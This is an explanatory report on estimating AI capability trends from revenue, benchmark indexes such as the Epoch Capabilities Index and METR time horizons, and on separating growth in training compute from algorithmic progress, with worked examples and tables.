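# Inferring AI capability trends from benchmarks, deployment and revenue

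## What is observed, what is hidden, and why they differ

An AI capability trend is the change over time in what the best AI systems can do. Most current interest is in large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and carry out longer office tasks. To train a model, a company uses computers to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Further training improves it at particular kinds of work. The model's ability depends mainly on how much computation the company used and the quality of the training methods and data.

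The leading companies disclose little about either. Outsiders see benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions), price lists, some usage data, and revenue figures, which are often leaked. Progress affects all of these through many intermediate steps, so they don't measure it directly.

### From the training run to the customer's bill

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates such figures from outside. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, through better methods or data. If a capability took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 now, algorithmic progress was 4x. The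 real rate is very uncertain. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

A company that uses ten times the compute of the base year, with methods four times as efficient, has 40 times the effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 OpenAI paper, described the idea as the compute needed to match the models of 2018 by simply scaling up those of 2012. It estimated that effective compute in the largest experiments rose 7.5-million-fold over those years, with a factor of 25 from better methods and a factor of 300,000 from more computation.

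Effective compute has known weaknesses as a concept. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that an innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and ten for an enormous one, so there may be no single efficiency gain to multiply by. Effective compute also combines two kinds of progress, reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities and reaching new ones, and researchers may get better at the first faster than the second. Algorithmic progress can therefore continue in a year when top capability doesn't grow. For example, distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, greatly reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but as Epoch AI notes, it does not let the same amount of compute reach a higher one.

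Training produces the internal frontier, which is the most capable model inside any company, released or not. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, gives the example of OpenAI launching GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 while another of its models, which had achieved gold-medal-level results at a leading mathematics competition, was still months from release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work such as AI research, and prefers "unreleased" for the wider group. The internal frontier model may or may not be internally deployed in this sense. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they ship, so even the company that owns the most capable model may not know exactly how capable it is.

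A release decision then sets the released frontier, which is the most capable model that customers can use, with the restrictions that apply to it. The company chooses what to release as well as when, so it can sell a smaller version or one that refuses certain requests. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large base model, keep it in-house, and distil it into the cheaper models that customers get.

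The remaining links are commercial. Companies charge developers by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word. The markup is the ratio of that price to the cost of serving the customer, so a price can fall because serving got cheaper or because the seller accepted less profit. Diffusion is growth in use as more people and firms adopt a technology, and it can continue with no change in capability. AI use still has plenty of room to spread. In the US Census Bureau survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the turn of 2026, and 57% of those used it in three functions or fewer. The last link is serving capacity, the number of tokens the companies' chips can produce in a given period.

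### Revenue as price times quantity

Revenue *R* is the average price per token *P* multiplied by the number of tokens sold *Q*:

*R* = *P* × *Q*

That much is true by definition. All the interest is in *Q*, which one can write as

*Q* = min{ *N* × *d*(*K*, *P*), *S* }

*K* is the capability of the released frontier, *N* is the number of adopters, *d* is the number of tokens an average adopter wants at that capability and price, and *S* is the serving capacity. The "min" means that sales equal the smaller of what customers want and what the companies can serve.

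Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, give the demand side a definite form. Each potential customer has a quality threshold and pays only if the model clears it, so a better model wins more customers. The price at which a company can sell *t* tokens from a model of quality *q* is then

*p* = *ω f*(*q*) − *δt*

where *f* rises with quality and *ω* and *δ* are positive constants. Selling more tokens means a lower price, and a better model shifts the whole line up. The thresholds are a useful warning about the formula for *Q*: *N* is partly a consequence of *K*, since some people adopt because the model improved.

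Hao and Merrill's demand curve leaves out time. A customer starts buying as soon as the model clears their threshold, whereas real firms take months or years to hear of a product, try it and rebuild their work around it. The simplification is reasonable for their purpose of working out how much a profit-seeking company should spend on training. But anyone who fitted the formula to a few years of actual sales would attribute late adopters' purchases to improvements in the model.

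### One year, two explanations

Economists would call this an identification problem. Under the definition in *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a quantity is identified only if different values of it imply different observable data. If two values imply the same data, neither more of that data nor a better statistical technique can tell them apart. The textbook example dates from 1915, when Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (Working, 1927) makes the general point that whether a curve through prices and quantities approximates demand or supply depends on which of the two varied more.

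Suppose an AI company's revenue rises 4x in a year because it sells 16x as many tokens at a quarter of the price per token (16 × ¼ = 4). These numbers are invented, but the revenue growth is plausible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew more than fourfold in 2025.

The effect of the price cut depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about 1.1 from token sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. At that elasticity, cutting the price to a quarter multiplies tokens sold by 4^1.1, or about 4.6, and raises revenue by only 15%. If capacity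 was ample, the further factor of 3.5 needed for a 16-fold rise in tokens must come from capability and adoption.

| | Capability year | Adoption year |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on sale in December | much better than January's | no better than January's |
| Tokens: effect of the price cut | ×4.6 | ×4.6 |
| Tokens: effect of better models | ×3.5 | ×1 |
| Tokens: effect of wider adoption | ×1 | ×3.5 |
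| Total tokens sold | ×16 | ×16 |
| Price per token | ×¼ | ×¼ |
| Revenue | ×4 | ×4 |

In the capability year, the company released a much better model, and existing customers used it for far more work than the lower price alone would have brought in. In the adoption year, no model on sale in December could do anything that January's best model couldn't. The price fell because engineers got the same ability from a smaller model or because the company accepted a lower margin, and firms that had been hesitating signed up. An analyst who has only price, tokens and revenue would see the same numbers in both years, and any mixture of the two explanations would fit them equally well.

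The elasticity of 1.1 is also uncertain. Demirer and colleagues measured how buyers move between providers of the same open model, and they say the market as a whole responds less in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, describes overall demand as inelastic, which means an elasticity below 1. At 0.5, the price cut would only double tokens, revenue would halve, and capability or adoption would have to account for the remaining factor of 8. Demirer and colleagues allow that the response could be much larger over several years, because firms take time to decide how to use the technology. At an elasticity of 2, the price cut would account for the whole 16x rise in tokens. An analyst would also get 2 by drawing a demand curve straight through the January and December figures, but that would repeat the pig iron mistake.

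A customer count would distinguish the two years in the table but may not in practice, because a better model attracts people who had no use for the old one, and long-standing customers keep finding new uses for an unchanged model. Running January's best model and December's best model on the same fresh tasks, under the same conditions, would distinguish the years, since the two models would score alike only in the adoption year. Benchmarks are an attempt at this, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. Without a good test, the December price of the capability that January's best model had is informative. In the adoption year, that price is a quarter of what it was in January. In the capability year, it is probably lower still, because the much better December model already sells for a quarter of the January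 price and weaker models usually cost less.

The company itself could measure a new model's effect on use better than any outsider, by offering the model to a random half of its customers at an unchanged price and comparing average use in the two halves. Because chance alone decides who gets the model, the difference is the model's effect. Demirer and colleagues describe this kind of random access as the ideal experiment for studying how customers switch between models, and regret that they do not have one.

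Even a perfect test of products on sale measures only the released frontier. A model released in December may have finished training in November, or the company may have held it internally since the previous year. In the second case, the jump in released capability doesn't show how fast the internal frontier moved in the meantime.

### Four distortions

Pricing is the most familiar reason that what is observed differs from what is hidden. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets the simple per-token price that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers, with no volume discounts, as a sign that they are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. If so, revenue understates what customers would pay. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling token prices. The statistical test behind that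 date can detect a break in the price series, but attributing the break to competition is an interpretation. Average prices can also hide a fall in the price of a given level of ability. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly level while the price of GPT-4-class ability fell about 1,000-fold in two years, apparently because buyers kept moving up to better models.

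Safety restrictions reduce or delay the capabilities companies release without changing the capabilities they have internally. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. *AI Behind Closed Doors* raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that companies also run their internal copies with fewer constraints than the public ones. When a public model refuses a class of tasks, its score on those tasks reflects the restriction as well as its ability.

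How much withheld models distort the trend outsiders see largely depends on whether the delay between internal and public availability is stable. If every model reached customers exactly six months late, outsiders would see the right rate of progress, six months behind. If the delay grows from six months to nine over a year, customers receive only nine months' worth of internal progress in that year, and progress seems to slow when it has not. A shrinking delay makes progress seem faster than it is. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before release, and that a company may keep other models for itself permanently. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable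 of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. These are a small group's opinions about the future, but they are a reason not to assume a constant delay.

Limited capacity caps the number of tokens a company can sell. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, on Epoch AI's figures, so a company whose demand jumps in the spring cannot build enough capacity to meet it by the autumn. It has to ration access, let the service slow down or raise prices. In the formula above, *Q* then equals *S*, and improving the model does not increase token sales. When a new data centre opens, sales can jump even if the model hasn't changed. A third possible explanation for the 16x year is therefore that new capacity met demand that already existed.

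### What rests on the trend

Forecasts of advanced AI are sensitive to quantities that are hard to observe. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, one of the best known, originally gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI relays Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Forecasts from revenue use public figures, but the cause of the growth is unclear. You and Bye say that continued growth depends partly on whether it comes from model progress or diffusion. They think revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while if model progress stopped tomorrow, so anyone relying on revenue to detect a stall would learn of it late.

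Regulation can also miss models that haven't been released. California's SB 53 is meant to address, among other things, loss of human control over frontier systems, a risk that can arise before any customer has access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules cover internal use incompletely, partly because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred. If a duty takes effect only at release, the company may already have been using the model for months to develop the next one.

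## Benchmark scores as a measure of the trend

Giving an old and a new model the same fresh tasks works as a comparison over a single year. Over longer periods it stops working, because any one test is either too hard for the old model or too easy for the new one. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that top scores get too close to the maximum to separate a good model from a better one. Following a trend for longer than that requires combining results from different tests.

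### One scale from many tests

The ECI is an attempt to do this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Progress would therefore look more than twice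 as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

In an invented example, model A has taken only an old test, model C only a new one, and model B both. Both tests have a slope *α* of 0.1. A score of *s* places a model ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/*α* points above the test's difficulty. On the old test A scores 50% and B 80%, so B is about 14 points ahead of A. On the new test B scores 20% and C 50%, so C is about 14 points ahead of B. Adding the two gaps puts C about 28 points ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test.

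The example assumed that the slopes were known. If the new test's slope were 0.2, the same four scores would put C only 7 points ahead of B. Another model that had taken both tests could show which slope is right. If it scored 90% on the old test, it would be 8 points ahead of B, and it should score 36% on the new test if the slope is 0.1 and 56% if the slope is 0.2. So the method needs many models that have taken more than one test, with scores well away from 0% and 100%. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index also includes old tests that are now saturated, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, to extend the series backwards.

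Two sets of scores can't be compared directly if they overlap too little. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's capabilities index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's testing document for Claude Mythos Preview, too few scores link this version to Epoch's public data for the two sets of values to be directly comparable.

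The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty would give the same predicted scores, as would adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rate such as 14 points a year therefore means little except in comparison with another rate on the same scale.

### How uncertain the index is

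Ho and colleagues found the single set of values that best fitted the scores. Their error bars showed how far one AI model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they were not probability intervals. In November 2026 the index moved to a Bayesian model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, this change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparison of AI models. The Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. An AI model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, with an interval that contains 90% of them. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, so an erratic benchmark has less influence on the result.

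The change gives the intervals a clearer meaning but does not guarantee that they are narrower. In Epoch AI's frontier table from before the change, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). At the current rate of progress, the gap between them equals about three weeks, while each interval spans more than five months. However, separate intervals are a poor guide to which of two models is better, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts both models' scores together. With the Bayesian version, one can count how often each model scores higher across the plausible solutions.

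The intervals depend on the assumption that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that tests image understanding. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four capabilities per model and adds human test-takers. In that analysis, the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist at agentic work (multi-step tasks done independently) around the summer of 2026, while human experts still led in fluid intelligence. The dates at which models would overtake the experts are uncertain because four of the ten runs converged on a different solution, which shifts the dates by a few months to years.

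### Has progress accelerated?

Reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI reports on its November 2026 dashboard that the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The end points of the earlier table give similar rates. Reasoning models rose about 15 points a year, from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Non-reasoning models rose about 6 points a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

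By mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Epoch AI gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. A leading score shows that a model ranks above others, but it doesn't imply that the model can do a particular job.

Two slopes on a chart are weak evidence of acceleration, because a flexible enough curve will find a bend in almost any data. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers therefore compared curves by how well they predicted results they had not seen. They used four measures of capability:

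- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can manage
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2

The study compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured the curve's errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the six months after the cutoff. The study also selected the data points in four different ways, for example using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and the broad conclusions held.

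Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on any one measure, so the study could not determine a growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

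The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can train models on such work by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. There is good evidence of faster progress in these fields but little elsewhere. The three measures also overlap, since the mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI, although METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used. *General capability*, a forum essay, objects that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure.

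The same essay compares the ECI with IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. On the ECI, the logistic formula determines which steps count as equal. If the upper part of the scale were stretched too far, reasoning models would seem to improve faster than they do, with no change in the ranking. o1-mini reached 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model passed that level until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. That order would be the same however the scale were stretched, so it supports the initial jump, but the steeper slope afterwards still depends on the spacing of the scale.

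Detecting a new acceleration quickly would be harder. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, it dated a 1.95-fold speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. That date may be too early, because the method fits a continuous line with one bend. Such a line cannot represent a sudden jump, so it would have to steepen beforehand to reach the higher level in time.

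### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do by themselves, uses a more natural unit, the estimated time a task takes a person. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes how METR calculates a trend from these times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the duration at which its chance of success is 50%. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date, and the slope gives a doubling time of about four months.

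A model with a time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour. The model itself may take minutes or many hours.

METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, including plenty that the model usually fails. It has few such tasks left for the strongest models. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, has a horizon of "at least 16 hours". If one later model had a true horizon of 20 hours and another of 200, METR could hardly distinguish them with these tasks, and it can't estimate a growth rate from lower bounds alone.

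The ECI could in principle fill the gap. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's estimate. But the conversion is based on weaker models than today's, and the ECI also has too few hard tests.

Even firm measurements would not settle the forecast. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable trend curves to METR's data and finds that all four fit equally well, though their forecasts differ widely.

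### Saturated, faulty and leaked tests

Near the top of a benchmark, a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated capability. With score *s* written as a fraction, the conversion is approximately

error in capability = error in score / (*α* × *s*(1 − *s*))

The product *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score causes about five times as much error in the capability estimate at 95%. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In that model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post warns readers not to trust the exact curves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on this benchmark, which by the same formula would imply a margin of about ±10 points.

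Epoch's Bayesian version gives a smaller increase in uncertainty because it assumes that scores become less noisy near the ceiling. The uncertainty grows by a factor of 2.3 at 95% and 3.6 at 98%. The assumption is reasonable for random variation, since chance can do little to lower the score of a model that gets nearly everything right.

The formula makes less sense when a test has faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of a test, a perfect model scores about 90%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the formula would place that model 22 points above the test's difficulty. No later model could score higher, so the chart would go flat even while models kept improving. *General capability* makes the same point about saturation in general, that slower score growth near 100% does not show that ability is growing more slowly. New benchmarks can also mislead. Ho and colleagues think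 their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because so few models have done well on them.

Leaked questions raise benchmark scores because a model that saw a problem and its solution in training may be remembering the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, notes that the model's score falls to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of the fall may come from harder problems, so the 61-point difference may overstate the effect of memorisation. It still shows that a perfect score on old, public material is weak evidence of how a model will perform on new material.

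Companies can also train towards a benchmark without seeing its questions, and can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting. Training towards a benchmark is harder to correct for. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do more of it. If so, the index understates how far these models trail proprietary ones.

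### The software around the model and the cost of an answer

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the interactive puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3, scored GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9%, the figure given in OpenAI's announcement, on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

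The standard harness is better for comparing models, because the software stays the same while the model changes. The higher score may be closer to what a customer gets from a complete product. A chart that showed an earlier model on the standard harness and Astra on OpenAI's would make a software improvement look like a better model. However, a harness that is kept for years may stop bringing out what new models can do.

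Spending works in a similar way. A reasoning model can often raise its score by producing more working or by making several attempts. Where a model had results at several settings, Ho and colleagues took the best. OpenAI's "Pro" versions put more computation into each answer, and Epoch's earlier table shows their lead over the ordinary versions:

| Model | ECI, ordinary version | ECI, Pro version | Difference |
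|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

These differences are small compared with the intervals around each score, but the Pro version scored higher every time. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to the ordinary GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the index rose at about 12 points a year. Using GPT-5.5 Pro as the endpoint instead gives a rate of between 16 and 17 points a year, about a quarter of which comes from switching to a more expensive version.

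A trend in benchmark scores should be measured at a fixed cost per task. Suppose January's model solves 50% of tasks at $1 each and 65% at $10 each, and December's model solves 54% and 70% at the same costs. A chart of headline scores might show January's model at $1 and December's at $10, a gain of 20 percentage points. The gain at a fixed cost is 4 points at $1 and 5 points at $10. Anyone could get the rest by paying ten times as much per task for January's model. That part of the gain can't recur every year, because few customers will keep multiplying their spending by ten.

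Fixing the cost in dollars still lets prices affect the measured trend, because a dollar buys more tokens after a price cut. Fixing the amount of computation would avoid this, but companies don't disclose it.

The main advantage of benchmarks over sales figures is that, at a fixed amount of computation, a score doesn't depend on the company's markup or on how many firms have adopted the product. Release decisions can still affect benchmark results, because outside testers can run a model only once they have access to it, and only in the version they are given. In the results table for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the scores for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 come from tests with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, so refusals may have lowered some of them.

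## Separating compute from algorithms

A rising benchmark score doesn't show whether the improvement came from more training compute or from better methods and data. Forecasters care about the difference because companies may run short of chips or money for larger training runs while still finding better methods. Separating the two requires an estimate of each model's training compute.

### What counts as training compute

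Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the top five language models has grown 5x a year, doubling every 5.2 months, and puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. For an open-weight model, training compute is easy to estimate from the number of parameters and training tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies rarely publish either number for closed models, and there are no reliable public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Most of the evidence on algorithmic progress therefore comes from open-weight models and from models released in 2025 or earlier.

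A better model doesn't always take more compute to train. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, yet it scores 12 points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4, an xAI model with similar performance released a month earlier.

A single figure also leaves out some of the computation used to train the model. Most estimates cover pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and companies publish so little about it that Epoch AI could not estimate a reliable trend. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 5 for reinforcement learning in one year, then 100 and 60 in the next. Its total compute rises by about half, but an analyst who counted only pre-training would see no growth and would credit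 algorithms with the whole improvement.

Distillation causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and used 3% of the compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Companies also use compute to run many experiments in search of better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one version of its model that training compute is only a tenth of all research compute.

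### Why a steady trend can't be split

The standard approach is a regression with one term for compute and one for time:

capability = *b* + *k* × log₁₀(training compute) + *g* × years

Here *k* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and *g* is the number of points that better algorithms and data add each year at fixed compute. A company that only wants to match last year's capability can give up *g* points' worth of compute, which is *g*/*k* powers of ten. So

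algorithmic progress = 10^(*g*/*k*) per year

Growth of 5x a year is 0.7 powers of ten, so larger training runs add 0.7*k* points a year. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, then 0.7*k* + *g* = 14, and many pairs of values satisfy that equation:

| Points per tenfold increase in compute (*k*) | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms (*g*) | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
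| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 126x |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 5x |
| 15 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.7x |
| 20 | 14 | 0 | none |

Every row fits a steady trend perfectly. Compute and algorithms improve together so closely that it is impossible to tell from the data which one is responsible, a problem statisticians call collinearity. The same identification problem arises with revenue.

Real training runs don't follow the trend exactly, and the deviations provide a little information about *k*. If the correlation between log compute and release date is 0.95, the margin of error on *k* is about three times as wide as it would be with no correlation. At 0.99, it is seven times as wide.

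Models released at the same time with very different amounts of compute would help estimate *k*, but only if their developers had equally good methods. Suppose the true *k* is 10, true algorithmic progress is 5x a year, and two companies release models in the same month, one with ten times the compute of the other. If the company with more compute has better methods, worth 5 points, its model scores 15 points higher, and an analyst would conclude that *k* is 15 and that algorithmic progress is 1.7x a year. If its methods are 5 points worse, the gap is only 5 points, and the analyst would conclude that *k* is 5 and that algorithmic progress is 126x a year.

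### Companies choose their compute

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. It modelled how a language model's prediction error falls with its size, training data and the calendar year. Its central estimate was about 3x a year, and it found that growth in compute had contributed even more than algorithms. The regression assumed that everyone training models in a given year had equally good methods, and Whitfill (2025) objects to this assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

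In practice, companies test their methods in small experiments and then decide how large a model to train. Let *q* be the number of points by which a developer's methods are better or worse than the average for that year. In the notation used above, Whitfill's result is

estimated *k* = true *k* + Cov(log compute, *q*) / *V*

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if developers with better methods tend to use more compute, and *V* is the variation in log compute that remains after removing its time trend. When compute follows the calendar closely, *V* is small, so even a weak link between compute and quality can cause a large error. Collinearity therefore makes the selection problem worse.

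The direction of the error is hard to know. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the estimate of *k* too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. But a company with much better methods could lead the market with a modest training run and have no reason to pay for a larger one, which would cause the opposite errors.

Whitfill's evidence weakly supports the second case. The exponent that relates prediction error to the amount of training data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but was about 0.04 in the 2024 regression. A first-pass correction would divide the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by nine. Efficiency would then grow about 1.13x a year instead of 3x, and would double in about six years instead of eight months.

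That correction is very rough. Whitfill says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the difference to the size of the models in its data. Whitfill also ran simulations in which true progress was 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, but the simulations show that ordinary business decisions could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

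### Using families of models

Ho and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating *k* from models built with the same methods and data. Meta released each generation of its open-weight LLaMA models in several sizes that shared both, so differences in capability within a generation should come mainly from compute. The study measured *k* in three generations, with four models in each, and used the average to subtract the effect of compute from every model's capability. The remainder measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and its growth over time among frontier models gives *g*.

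The study used an unscaled version of the ECI on which GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 apart. On that scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 on average, and better algorithms add 0.297 a year. Algorithmic progress is then 10^(0.297/0.39), or about 6x a year. The three families give quite different answers:

| Family | Gain from a tenfold increase in compute | Gain a year from algorithms | Algorithmic progress per year (95% interval) |
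|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) |

The full range is therefore 1x to 50x. An error in *k* affects the estimate twice. If *k* is too low, more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms, which raises *g*, and the formula then divides by the smaller *k*. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

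The study estimates that algorithms added between 0.1 and 0.5 a year at fixed compute, while the frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55. Algorithms could therefore account for from less than a fifth to about nine-tenths of the improvement, with a central estimate of a little over half.

The estimate also depends on which models are followed. The 6x figure comes from following the most capable models. Following the models with the best algorithms for their date, whatever their size, raises the central estimate to 9x. Including distilled models lowers it to about 5x. These changes are small compared with the differences between families.

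Ho and colleagues also considered estimating *k* from all models at once, which would provide much more data. They expected this to overestimate *k*, because later models usually have both more compute and better algorithms. In the extreme case, the regression would attribute all of the improvement to compute, as in the last row of the earlier table.

The family method still assumes that other developers gain as much from extra compute as Meta did. Even Meta might have gained a different amount with a more balanced recipe. As Whitfill, Snodin and Becker point out, Llama 3 models of every size were trained on the same text, so the larger ones had more parameters but no more data. Developers at the frontier have probably increased both together.

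### Catching up is different from leading

A more direct method tracks the training compute needed to reach a fixed score. An analyst picks a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through the results. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute, with no need to estimate *k*.

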